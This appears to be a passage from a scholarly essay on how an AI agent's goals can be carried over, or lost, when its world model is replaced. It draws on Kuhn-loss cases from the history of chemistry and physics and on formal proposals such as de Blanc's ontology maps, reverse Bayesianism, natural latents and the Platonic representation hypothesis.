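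Vihalemm (2000), in *The Kuhn-loss Thesis and the Case of Phlogiston Theory*, defends the phlogiston theory as the first real scientific theory in chemistry but denies that its replacement involved any loss. On this view, phlogiston as an ancient "principle" that gives bodies their qualities belonged to pre-scientific natural philosophy, while phlogiston as a theoretical term helped chemists describe combustion and its reversal. Lavoisier discarded the explanations that came with the ancient principle and kept the scientific achievements. For example, a metalworker who had learned from Stahl to recover metal from its calx with charcoal could still do so.

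This argument risks making the conclusion true by definition, since anything that Lavoisier discarded can be classed as pre-scientific. Kuhn warned against a similar move at the start of *Structure*, where he wrote that theories are not unscientific just because they have been discarded. Vihalemm does offer an independent test of whether a theory is scientific, namely whether it treats nature as governed by universal quantitative laws, as Newton's physics does. But the phlogiston theory was qualitative, as Vihalemm accepts, so the test does not clearly separate the scientific phlogiston from the ancient one.

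In *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, Chang argues, without relying on the example of metals, that Lavoisier's theory had failures of its own, which historians tend to overlook. Lavoisier thought that the heat of a fire comes out of oxygen gas as the gas becomes part of a solid or liquid. Gunpowder burns without any surrounding air, using oxygen that is already in solid form, so on this theory it should not give off as much heat as it does. Priestley had also reported curious experiments, such as passing "nitrous vapour" into distilled water, which sparkled and turned first blue and then green. Lavoisier and his allies ignored many results of this kind.

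Chang concludes that it is hard to tell whether phlogiston theory or Lavoisier's theory fitted the evidence better, because there was no agreed way to weigh one success against another. The English chemist Henry Cavendish wrote in 1784 that phlogiston explained all phenomena "at least as well as Mr. Lavoisier's" theory. Chang finds no contradictions in Cavendish's version of phlogiston theory, whereas Blumenthal and Ladyman find many.

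Kuhn was probably right that Lavoisier's chemists could not answer a question that phlogiston chemists had answered. But the old answer was poor, and it is hard to think of a goal that depended on it, other than having some answer. People who wanted to make metals, or to tell them apart from other substances, lost nothing.

### The cause of gravity

Kuhn discussed gravity at greater length. In the seventeenth century, mechanical philosophers such as Descartes wanted to explain every natural change by contact between pieces of matter. They thought they had rid science of the scholastics' habit of explaining a body's behaviour by its inner nature. Newton's law gave the strength of gravitational attraction without any such mechanism. Newton declined to guess at the cause in the *Principia*, and later Newtonians came to treat attraction as a basic property of matter. Kuhn called this a "reversion"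 to the scholastic type of explanation but, as Midwinter and Janssen note, insisted it was not a step backwards.

Dropping the demand for a mechanism helped chemists make progress. Robert Boyle and the followers of Descartes had explained why some substances combine more readily than others by imagining particles whose shapes fit together well or badly. Vihalemm points out that these shapes were arbitrary. Newton suggested that the particles attract one another over short distances but did not guess at the nature of the force. Chemists could then study the attractions by experiment, and compiled tables of which substances combine most strongly.

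In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity gave physicists an answer to the dropped question. In this theory, matter curves the space and time around it, and a freely falling body follows the straightest available path. Changes in the curvature spread at the speed of light, so the sun does not act on the earth instantaneously across empty space.

However, the answer only partly meets the old demand. General relativity would satisfy a follower of Descartes who wanted to know how the sun can influence the earth without acting at a distance. But one who wanted to identify the particles that push the earth towards the sun would learn that there are none. Until 1915 few people had reason to distinguish these two goals, because a theory of pushing particles would have satisfied both.

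### The factor of one third

Kuhn's own doctoral supervisor, the American physicist John Van Vleck, had spent years on a much clearer case of a loss that scientists later recovered, although Midwinter and Janssen believe that Kuhn never used it as an example. It concerns gases such as hydrogen chloride, whose molecules have a positive end and a negative end. The dipole moment μ of a molecule is the size of the separated charges multiplied by the distance between them. In an electric field E the molecules tend to line up with the field, and heat disturbs the alignment. At temperature T, the average moment along the field is

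Cμ²E/kT,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and C is a number that the theory has to supply.

In classical physics C is 1/3. In a weak field, a molecule is about 1 + μE cos θ/kT times as likely to point at angle θ to the field as it would be without the field. Its moment along the field is μ cos θ. When the product of these is averaged over all directions, the cos θ term vanishes, leaving μ²E/kT times the average of cos² θ. That average is 1/3, because the squares of a direction's cosines along three perpendicular axes add up to 1 and the three axes are equivalent. The result hardly depends on how one pictures the molecule.

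The old quantum theory, which physicists used until 1925, allowed molecules to rotate only in certain ways, so the average no longer gave a factor of 1/3. C now depended on the model of the molecule and on how one imposed the quantum conditions. Wolfgang Pauli calculated a value of 1.54 in 1921, and Linus Pauling calculated 4.57 a few years later. Quantum mechanics restored the factor of 1/3 in 1926 for a very wide range of models.

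Physicists use the formula to work out μ from measurements on the gas, and a larger C gives a smaller μ. With Pauli's value, the dipole moment of hydrogen chloride fell from 1.034 to 0.481, in units of 10⁻¹⁸ electrostatic units. Suppose a chemist had the goal of collecting gases with a dipole moment above 0.8 in these units:

| Theory | C | Does hydrogen chloride qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, 1912 | 1/3 | yes |
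| Old quantum theory, Pauli | 1.54 | no |
| Old quantum theory, Pauling | 4.57 | no |
| Quantum mechanics, 1926 | 1/3 | yes |

The gas itself had not changed. A chemist who threw it out in 1921 would have had to make it again in 1926.

At the time, it was not obvious that anything had been lost. Pauli remarked that the new factor depended on the model, and proposed a test. The charges in the molecule cannot be further apart than its two nuclei, and that distance was known from spectra, so a dipole moment that required a greater distance must be wrong. In 1924 the experimenter C. T. Zahn found that the limit was 6 times the classical value and 13 times the quantum one, so the test ruled out neither. Reliable measurements supporting 1/3 seem to have come only after quantum mechanics had restored it. Van Vleck then called the intervening results "wonderful nonsense". His best theoretical argument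 against them was that quantum results should approach classical ones at high temperatures, and Pauli's and Pauling's did not.

Midwinter and Janssen contrast this with a loss that physicists did notice. Over certain ranges, a material's refractive index falls as the frequency of the light rises. Experiments had shown that this happens around the frequencies that the material absorbs, which was consistent with classical theory. Early quantum theories put it around the orbital frequencies of the atom's electrons, which are quite different. Niels Bohr and others objected, and in 1924 Hendrik Kramers corrected the error.

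Both cases are hard to reconcile with Kuhn's later claim that a new theory keeps nearly all of its predecessor's quantitative successes. Physicists used the old quantum theory for about a decade, even though it gave the wrong frequencies for a well-known effect, because it explained spectra so well. The theory they had given up would have better served someone whose goal concerned refraction. Van Vleck's 1932 book is also a counterexample to Kuhn's claim about textbooks, since it discusses the loss at length.

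### What a loss does to a goal

A goal can remain definite even when an explanation it depends on is lost. A Newtonian who wants to know why the planets all travel in the same direction still has that goal and knows what would count as an answer, but does not have one.

When a new theory drops a question, it may still describe what a goal is about but no longer single it out. For example, an astronomer might want to keep a record of Mars's equant. In Newton's theory, Mars moves around the sun on an ellipse, with the sun at one focus and nothing at the other. Seen from the empty focus, the planet's direction stays within about an eighth of a degree of uniform rotation. The astronomer can therefore keep a record of the empty focus instead, if that is accurate enough. But nothing in Newton's theory gives that point a special role, and a student who had never heard of equants would have no reason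 to calculate where it is.

The new theory may also have nothing that corresponds to what the goal is about. Modern chemistry, for example, has no quantity that corresponds to the amount of phlogiston in a room. An agent with a goal about that amount can't simply supply its own definition, as the astronomer did. It first has to ask why the amount mattered.

### Measuring the goodness of air

Parts of a single goal can fare differently when the theory behind it changes. One example is the effort by investigators in several countries in the 1770s to measure how good the air was. Priestley had been testing samples by seeing how long a mouse could live in them. In 1772 he published a chemical test, in which he mixed the sample over water with "nitrous air" (nitric oxide). The mixture turned reddish brown and shrank, and it shrank more when the air was better for breathing. Priestley thought that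 breathing and burning fill the air with phlogiston until it can hold no more, so he took the shrinkage as a sign of how much phlogiston the sample could still absorb from the nitrous air. Marsilio Landriani, an Italian investigator, called an instrument for such tests a eudiometer, from a Greek word for fine weather.

A modern chemist would write the reaction as 2NO + O₂ → 2NO₂. Water absorbs the brown nitrogen dioxide, so how much the gas shrinks depends on how much oxygen there was. Blumenthal credits Priestley as the first to recognise that oxygen was fitter for breathing than ordinary air.

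The investigators wanted to measure how healthy air was, as well as whether people could breathe it. Physicians blamed fevers on the bad air of marshes, prisons and crowded towns, and hoped eudiometers would show which places were healthy. The historian Simon Schaffer's *Measuring Virtue* (1990) connects the instrument with Enlightenment plans to reform medicine and society.

Cavendish improved the procedure and tested the air on about sixty days in 1781, in very different kinds of weather. He found no difference he could be sure of, and none between London and Kensington, which was then outside the city. Later chemists worked out that his results correspond to about 20.8 per cent oxygen. The modern figure for dry air is 20.95 per cent.

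So either London's air was as healthy as Kensington's, or the eudiometer did not measure how healthy air is. "Good air" had meant both air that people can breathe and air that does not make them ill. Cavendish's measurements gave a reason to separate the two without a new theory, since he still believed in phlogiston and Lavoisier's chemistry had not yet replaced the old one.

Measuring how well air supports breathing became measuring oxygen. Safety officers do this today in mines and storage tanks, and Priestley would easily have understood why. This part of the goal carried over, and modern instruments achieve it far better than his did.

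Preventing fevers became a problem for other sciences, and physicians now explain the diseases of marshes and crowded towns by microbes, mosquitoes and contaminated water. Air can also be dangerous for reasons that have little to do with oxygen. Carbon monoxide can kill within minutes when it makes up 1 per cent of the air in a room, yet adding that much lowers the oxygen only from 20.95 to 20.74 per cent. An agent that replaced "good air" with "air containing enough oxygen" would consider the room safe.

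Nobody now tries to measure how much more phlogiston the air can absorb, or looks for a single natural property that makes air both breathable and free from disease. Governments publish air quality indexes, which resemble the old goal because they reduce the healthiness of air to one number. But officials design these indexes by choosing several pollutants and deciding how to combine them, and they normally leave out oxygen.

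### Whether to store a goal that nobody can now state

Some losses are temporary, so an agent has a reason not to delete a goal as soon as its theory stops supporting it. Physicists recovered the factor of 1/3 after five years. The resemblance between metals went unexplained for about a century until the electron theory, and the cause of gravity went unexplained for more than two centuries until general relativity.

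Historians discuss these cases partly because the losses were recovered, however, so the sample is biased. Midwinter and Janssen show that physicists recognised they had lost the factor of 1/3 only after they recovered it. Questions that scientists dropped and never took up again are much harder to find, and nobody knows how many there are.

The resources needed to store a goal depend on what the agent keeps. A written record takes almost none. But to keep the record understandable, the agent must keep using the old vocabulary or preserve enough examples to relearn it. It must also check the goal against each new theory. If it keeps materials in reserve in case the goal becomes achievable, it cannot use them for anything else.

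Suppose that storing a goal costs c a year, that each year there is a probability r that a new theory makes it usable again, and that having it back would then be worth V. The average wait is 1/r years, so the expected cost is c/r, and storing the goal is worthwhile only if V is greater than c/r. If the average wait is two hundred years, the goal must be worth more than two hundred years of storage. That condition is easy to meet when storage means keeping a page of notes, but it may not be when it means maintaining a warehouse.

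However, the agent may have no way to estimate V. If its utility function is like the coin-collecting robot's, no future described in the new model has a value, not even one in which the agent has recovered the goal. The agent would then need another basis for deciding whether to store the goal. It could adopt a general policy before its theory changes, while it can still judge how much the goal matters. Or its designers could tell it to keep such goals until they have reviewed them.

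An agent that stores a goal may also recover the wrong one later. If it had kept only the words "measure the goodness of air", it might use the first oxygen meter it found. It would do better if it had also kept a note of what the measurements were for, with some examples of places that people considered unhealthy. Original measurements are worth keeping too. Later chemists could convert Cavendish's results into percentages of oxygen because he had recorded exactly how he mixed the gases and how much they shrank, not just his conclusion that the air was equally good every day.

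## Formal maps from an old model to a new one and what they assume

An agent with no record of what its goal was for may have to convert its utility function using only its old and new world models. De Blanc devised a procedure for this case, and other researchers have since proved results about when concepts carry over from one model to another. These methods all assume that the two models share something, and the shared part is often something Kuhn and Feyerabend questioned.

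### Two models that can simulate each other

De Blanc's procedure applies to finite state models, which have a finite number of states that the agent cannot observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the model enters a state, and the agent receives a sensor reading. The probability of each state depends on the action and the previous state, and the probability of each reading depends on the current state. For a model with n states, the state probabilities form an n × n matrix Tᵃ for each action a, and the reading probabilities form a matrix A. Each column of these matrices corresponds to one state.

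The old model O₀ and the new model O₁ must have the same actions and the same possible readings. Since the utility function U scores only old states, the agent needs a map φ from new states to old ones. It can then score a new state by translating it and applying U, which gives the new utility function U∘φ. The map is stochastic, meaning that it may assign a new state to several old ones with different probabilities. The utility of a new state x is then an average over the old states y:

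(U∘φ)(x) = Σ φ(y | x) U(y).

To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a map from old states to new ones, written φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse. The two maps should let each model simulate the other. For example, the agent could predict an action's effect in the new model by translating the current state into old terms, applying the old model, and translating the result back. The matrix for these three steps is φ⁻¹T₀ᵃφ, which should be close to T₁ᵃ. Translating a state should also leave its predicted readings nearly unchanged, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

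De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two probability distributions p and q it is D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero when they match and large when q gives a low probability to something that p makes likely. For matrices, one adds up the divergences of the columns. The procedure chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

Σₐ [D(T₁ᵃ‖φ⁻¹T₀ᵃφ) + D(T₀ᵃ‖φT₁ᵃφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + D(A₀‖A₁φ⁻¹).

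In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten runs of a search program was this:

| New cell | Old cell that φ assigns to it | Chance of returning to the same new cell after a round trip |
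|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.715 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each | 0.276 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.715 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

U∘φ gives cell 5 a utility of 1 and every other cell 0, so the agent walks to the end of the longer corridor. De Blanc thought this was the most plausible answer, but also mentioned stopping one step short because the corridor is longer than expected. In the old model, the last cell was both the right end and three steps from the left end. The procedure maps the new right end to the old one because the sensors detect ends. If the designers had wanted the agent to stand three steps from a door on the left, U∘φ would send it to the wrong cell.

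In the round trip from five cells to four and back, the middle cell returns to itself only 27.6 per cent of the time and usually comes back as one of its neighbours. De Blanc's description of the round trips as close to leaving every state where it was is therefore fair for the end cells but not for the middle one. Suppose an agent with the five-cell model wants to stand in the middle, adopts the four-cell model, and later goes back to five cells. If it translates its utility function each time, the five cells end up with utilities of 0, 0.270, 0.276, 0.283 and 0, so the agent now slightly prefers the fourth cell to the middle one.

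De Blanc also required that φ depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. But a goal may depend on a label. For example, a robot might be in a house with two rooms that look the same to it, and its only action might be to walk from one to the other. The owner wants the robot to wait in the room where the owner's grandmother was born. Even if the new model is identical to the old one, a map that swaps the rooms and a map that takes each room to itself both have a divergence of zero, so the search could return either.

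### Well defined but not what the agent wants

Colthurst (2013) accepted that U∘φ is a well-defined function on the new states but doubted that it is the utility function the robot really wants. Suppose a robot's world is a line of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and the utility of each position is its number. The robot then discovers that the line has a hundred positions, ten within each old one. The obvious map divides the new number by ten and rounds down, so positions 50 to 59 all have a utility of 5. The robot is indifferent between 50 and 59, yet it would work to move from 59 to 60. Colthurst thought it should value every step, as it would if its utility at position x were x/10.

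Colthurst's remedy is to consider every utility function whose average over the new positions within each old position equals the old utility. (The function x/10 is 0.45 too high, but by the same amount everywhere, so the difference affects no choice.) The robot then picks one of these functions using its meta-preferences, or preferences about utility functions. It might, for example, favour smooth or simple functions. Colthurst thought the robot's designers would have to supply good meta-preferences along with a good utility function. If they made the robot cautious about gambling with one resource and it later discovered another, the original utility function would not determine how cautious to be with the new one.

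A reader replied that de Blanc's φ is stochastic and so need not produce jumps. This is true in the corridor example. If the goal had been to get as far right as possible, with utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new utilities would be 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. But the reply does not answer the more general objection. De Blanc's procedure minimises a quantity that does not include U, so two agents with the same models and quite different goals would get the same map, which may suit prediction but not a particular goal.

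Colthurst also thought that agents would rarely need to construct φ, because almost any evidence that leads an agent to change its ontology would also suggest how to map between the old ontology and the new one. Special relativity, for instance, came with rules for combining velocities. This seems too optimistic as a general claim, since Lavoisier's evidence gave chemists no way to convert an amount of phlogiston into an amount of anything else.

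### Kinds that cut across each other

Some loss is unavoidable when an agent keeps only the new kinds and these cut across the old ones. The following illustration uses invented numbers. A physician who believes in the four humours sorts plants into "hot" ones, which are worth having (utility 1), and "cold" ones, which are not (utility 0). A later botanist sorts the same plants into two families, C and D. The table gives the share of all plants in each combination:

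| | Family C | Family D |
|---|---|---|
| Hot (utility 1) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Cold (utility 0) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Suppose the physician's successor can see only which family a plant belongs to. The utility that minimises the average squared error for a family is the average utility of its members, which is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for C and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for D. The original utilities had a variance of 0.25. The variance within each family is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which the new utility function cannot represent, so the successor has lost 0.16/0.25 = 64 per cent of the variation that the physician cared about.

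If the botanist's families only subdivided the old kinds, every family would be wholly hot or wholly cold, with a utility of exactly 1 or 0, and no information would be lost. Having more kinds does not guarantee this, because even a botanist with twenty families loses information if the members of any one family differ in utility.

The figure of 0.8 also depends on which plants exist. A gardener paid according to the successor's utilities could breed cold plants of family C, each worth 0.8 by those utilities but nothing by the old standard. Noticing the problem would require testing the plants for heat and cold, and anyone who can do that could record all four combinations and keep the original utilities. Kuhn's no-overlap principle allows this as long as the old labels are used only for the goal and not to state laws.

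### Adding possibilities without replacing any

Decision theorists have studied a milder change, in which an agent becomes aware of possibilities it had never considered. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) begins with the acts available to an agent and the consequences the agent knows of. A state specifies which consequence each act would have, so two acts and two consequences give 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to 3² = 9. Discovering a third act instead raises it to 2³ = 8 and splits each of the original states in two.

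Two of their axioms connect the agent before and after a discovery. One requires the agent to keep its ranking of lotteries over the old consequences, so the new utility function agrees with the old one wherever the old one applied. The other requires it to keep its preferences between acts that differ only in states it already knew about, so the probabilities of old states keep their ratios. Karni and Vierø call this rule reverse Bayesianism. For example, someone who thinks tonight's film is twice as likely to be German as French may realise it could also be Italian. If Italian gets a probability of 0.4, German must get 0.4 and French 0.2.

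An agent like this never has an ontological crisis, since every old consequence keeps its utility. But this is because no discovery that Karni and Vierø consider removes or splits an old consequence, the way relativity split "having more mass". When Oedipus learned that Jocasta might be his mother, "marrying Jocasta" split into two outcomes that he valued very differently. Karni and Vierø do discuss the change from Newton to relativity, but they treat it as a change of belief about familiar things. On their account, Newtonians could conceive that light from a moving flashlight travels at 186,300 miles per second, but thought it impossible. Kuhn would object that relativity also changed the concepts of space and time that people use to describe a speed.

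In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson deny that reverse Bayesianism is a general requirement of rationality. When physicists first became aware of special relativity, they rightly changed the relative probabilities of two hypotheses they already had: that the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion, and that it does not. The same can happen when an agent only draws a finer distinction. A filmgoer with poor French and German realises that films differ in how difficult their language is. The cinema's owner is simple-minded, so the film's language is probably easy, and the filmgoer associates easy language with thrillers. A thriller therefore becomes more likely relative to a comedy, even though the filmgoer was already aware of both possibilities.

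A defender of the rule could say that the sentence "the speed of light is the same for every observer" expressed one proposition before relativity and a different one afterwards, so the ratios between the old propositions would be unaffected. Steele and Stefánsson reject this reply as ad hoc. It is close to Kuhn's view of meaning, but it would not help the rule much. If the physicists' old propositions are not the ones they now consider, preserving the old ratios does not tell them what to believe about the new ones. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that growing awareness replaces the whole space of possibilities. The propositions may be the same, but the agent's understanding of how they relate to one another changes, so no belief is guaranteed to stay fixed.

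Later work has relaxed the rule or changed the account of what happens when awareness grows. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allowed a discovery to rule out states the agent had thought possible. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) separates revising the possibilities from assigning probabilities to them, and argues that the first needs a theory before anyone can define a rule for the second. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) defends orthodox Bayesianism with the view that awareness grows when an agent becomes able to draw finer distinctions. On that view, new possibilities always subdivide old ones, as in the harmless version of the plant example. This fits the filmgoer well, but it fits the Copernican astronomers only if they kept the Ptolemaic distinction between planets and other bodies when they drew their own.

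### Natural latents

De Blanc's agent has both models in front of it when it looks for a map. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask what an agent could know in advance, before it has seen the model that will replace its own. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who each explain the same observations with latent variables, which are quantities that the agents do not observe directly. For two observations X₁ and X₂ and a latent variable Λ, there are three conditions:

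- **Agreement on observables:** Alice and Bob give every combination of values of X₁ and X₂ the same probability.
- **Mediation:** once the value of Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** one can work out Λ from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the observables and each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

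Both directions have short proofs when the conditions hold exactly. For the "if" part, once the value of Bob's latent variable is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Both of these equal Alice's latent variable, so they always equal each other, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Fixing Bob's variable therefore also fixes Alice's. For the "only if" part, Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once X₁ is known. If Alice's variable is a function of whatever latent variable Bob uses, it must be a function of X₁. The same argument shows that it must be a function of X₂, so it is redundant.

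If Alice holds the old theory and Bob its successor, the function from Bob's variable to Alice's serves as φ. A goal stated in terms of a natural latent therefore carries over to any successor theory that agrees with the old one about X₁ and X₂ and fully explains the connection between them. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this result to check whether their concepts are likely to survive into future paradigms. The theorem guarantees only that the function exists, so someone still has to find it.

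Their main physical example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Measuring any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, which is redundancy. Once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk gives almost no information about the state of a distant one, which is mediation. Both conditions hold only approximately, but the theorem allows for small errors. As a numerical example, Wentworth and Lorell imagine flipping a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, noting whether heads or tails came up more often, and then doing the same with another thousand flips. The two majorities nearly always match. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the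 majority.

This is compatible with Feyerabend's claim that nothing in the kinetic theory is exactly what thermodynamics meant by "temperature", since the conditions hold only approximately. For two litres of air the approximation is excellent. But temperatures estimated from the energies of two groups of a hundred molecules typically differ by about 12 per cent, so redundancy fails and the theorem guarantees little. Thermodynamics and the kinetic theory also give different predictions for some observations, such as those of Brownian motion. The theorem allows for this, because X₁ and X₂ need not include everything the agents can observe, but it guarantees nothing about concepts that depend on the observations left out.

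Natural latents do not always exist. Two observations have an exact natural latent only if some quantity that can be read off either observation accounts for the whole connection between them. In the plant example, let X₁ be whether a plant is hot or cold, and X₂ its family. The two are correlated, but each leaves the other uncertain, so nothing informative can be read off both, and no exact natural latent exists. A concept that isn't a natural latent may still translate well into the successor theory, but Alice cannot count on it beforehand. The same is true of a goal that depends on an object's history. If someone wants the coin that their grandfather once carried, no examination of the coin will reveal whether it is the right one, so redundancy fails.

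### What the two models have to share

In each of these cases, the agent compares the old and new models using something that the change of theory leaves unchanged. De Blanc's two models have the same sensor readings, and Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the same observations. The plant example requires someone who can sort individual plants by both the old kinds and the new. Karni and Vierø's agent can recognise the same set of consequences before and after a discovery.

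Feyerabend's and Kuhn's doubts that observation is independent of theory are serious if the shared observations are statements such as "the pendulum is swinging", but they have less force against de Blanc's procedure. A camera outputs the same numbers whatever theory the robot holds, and the procedure uses only how often each reading occurs in each state, so nobody has to interpret the readings. The assumption of shared observations is therefore more reasonable for a machine with fixed sensors than for a community of scientists, who choose their instruments partly based on theory.

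Besides raw data, natural latents require the agents to agree on how to divide their observations into X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell typically picture two parts of the world that are separated in space or time. This requirement seems harmless for chunks of gas, because a Newtonian and a quantum physicist can both point to the left and right halves of a container. Agreeing on a division is harder when the theories disagree about what the separate objects are.

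Shared observations may also be too coarse for the goal. Two models can agree perfectly about every reading while the goal depends on a difference that no reading reveals, like the difference between the two rooms. (This is not the same as defining the goal over the readings, since here they serve only to connect the models.)

### Whether trained networks come to share concepts

Wentworth and Lorell say there is ample evidence that different minds converge on similar concepts. That evidence includes a 2024 study in which Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on a common representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. If this is true, an artificial agent that replaces its model with a better one may find most of its old concepts in the new one.

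A network's representation of an input is a list of numbers it computes from that input. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes the original test, in which Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten others that a vision network represented most similarly, did the same for the captions with a language model, and counted how many of the ten neighbours matched. More capable language models had more matches with the vision networks.

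Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with far more images to choose from. For one pair of networks, 13.5 per cent of neighbours matched with 1,024 candidates, compared with about 1 per cent by chance. With 15 million candidates, only 0.8 per cent matched. They attribute the drop to the closer neighbours available in a larger collection. For a picture of a car, the vision network's nearest neighbour may now be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make of car. Agreement stayed stable when they enlarged the neighbourhood in proportion to the collection. They conclude that the networks agree on broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. They also found that the trend towards greater agreement with more capable language models levels off for recent models.

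This distinction matters for a goal given by example. Suppose an agent is asked to collect more pictures like a certain picture of a car. It would collect pictures of cars with either network, but with one it would pick cars in the same pose and with the other cars of the same make. The request doesn't determine which the user meant.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, question the measures because larger networks can look more alike by chance. Their representations are longer lists of numbers, which raises some similarity scores even for unrelated inputs. They also have more layers, and because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, more layers give more chances of a high score. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions for 204 pairs of vision and language models so that the captions no longer matched the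 images, recalculated the scores, and counted only similarity above that level. On a global measure, which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs at once, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On a measure of whether inputs have the same nearest neighbours in both models, it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which things are near each other, but found little evidence that they converge on the overall arrangement.

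Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies disagree largely because they apply tests of different strength. Agreement on all distances is the stricter test, because it guarantees agreement on neighbours, whereas networks can agree on neighbours and still disagree on distances. Shi and colleagues also found that the shuffling correction can remove a global trend when researchers report the best match over all layers. With fixed layers, the trend kept its direction, so they regard global convergence as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) takes an intermediate position, that networks share a structure of relations but not exact distances. Part of its evidence is that networks agree on the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs. Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the links that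 two networks share join an input to its nearest neighbour, so this agreement adds less to the earlier evidence than it seems to.

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for an agent's goals, because it compares models that predict the results of actions. The team trained several such models on five simulated tasks, including navigating a maze and handling a rope. The models differed in the vision network that supplied their input. During training, most of them came to group states in more similar ways. The exception was a model that used ResNet, an older design of vision network. It reached the goal in 76 per cent of maze trials, slightly more often than three of the others (72 to 74 per cent), but its grouping of states stayed unlike that of the reference model used for all the comparisons. Models can therefore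 plan about equally well with different internal categories.

Li and colleagues also connected parts of two trained models with a small adapter, a network that learns to convert one model's internal states into the other's. For several pairs, the combined model could still plan with limited loss. The adapter is in effect a learned φ, so the result is encouraging for anyone who wants to attach an old goal to a new model. However, planning well on a task does not show that the adapter preserves every distinction a goal might need.

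*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar representations need not be about the same thing, since both networks may have picked up the same accidental correlation. Together, the tests make it likely that broad categories carry over between networks with similar training. They give much less support to fine distinctions, and none of them compares an agent's concepts before and after a change of theory. The networks also learned mostly from pictures and text produced by people who already shared concepts, so some of the agreement may come from those shared concepts.

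An average over many inputs can also hide the change that matters. If a Ptolemaic and a Copernican astronomer grouped a thousand objects, from horses to fixed stars, they would agree about almost all of them but disagree about the sun, the moon and the earth. That disagreement would hardly affect the score, but it would change what the observatory has to watch.

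## When a goal lapses and when it merely fails

De Blanc's procedure matches every new state to one or more old ones, so it always produces a complete utility function. If an agent that wanted to please Zeus adopted a model without gods, the procedure would still assign every state a utility, and the agent could not tell from those utilities that the new model had no Zeus in it. An agent needs some other way to distinguish a goal it has failed to achieve from one that has lost its content.

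### A definition of lapse

One can think of a goal as a rule that sorts the states of the agent's current world model into those in which it has achieved the goal and those in which it has not. The rule may give no verdict on some states. Then:

- The goal is frustrated if the rule gives a verdict on the actual state and the verdict is "not achieved".
- It lapses in part if the rule gives no verdict on some of the states that the model allows.
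- It lapses wholly if the rule gives no verdict on any of them.

When a patient dies, the physician's goal of curing them has failed, but the physician still knows what a cure would have been. If someone wanted to please Zeus and then stopped believing in any gods, that goal seems to have lapsed, because their new world model contains no state in which Zeus is pleased or displeased.

"Seems" is necessary because philosophers disagree about sentences with empty names. Bertrand Russell thought that "The king of France is wise" is false, because it claims in part that there is a king of France. P. F. Strawson thought that the sentence presupposes a king, and that without one the question of its truth does not arise. If Russell is right, "Zeus is pleased" is false in every state of the world without gods, and the goal of pleasing him has merely failed. If people's lives also go worse when they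 don't get what they want, then Russell's view implies that everyone who ever tried to please Zeus was harmed by failing.

The definition also depends on which states the agent still considers possible. A person who thinks Zeus is very unlikely to exist can still have the definite goal of pleasing him, because Zeus exists and is pleased in some of the states that person considers possible.

### Desires that are called off

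*Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), a post on a philosophy blog, explains a theory by Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley that resembles Strawson's. In their view, every desire has an object and a condition. If the condition is met, the desire is satisfied if the person gets the object and thwarted if they don't. If the condition isn't met, the desire is cancelled, just as a conditional bet is off when its condition fails. Their examples include wanting an ice cream later if one still feels like it, and a child's desire for Santa to have a nice Christmas.

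A person who no longer feels like ice cream still knows what would count as getting one, but nothing in an adult's model would count as Santa having a nice Christmas. Only the wish about Santa has lapsed in the sense defined above, so cancellation is broader than lapsing.

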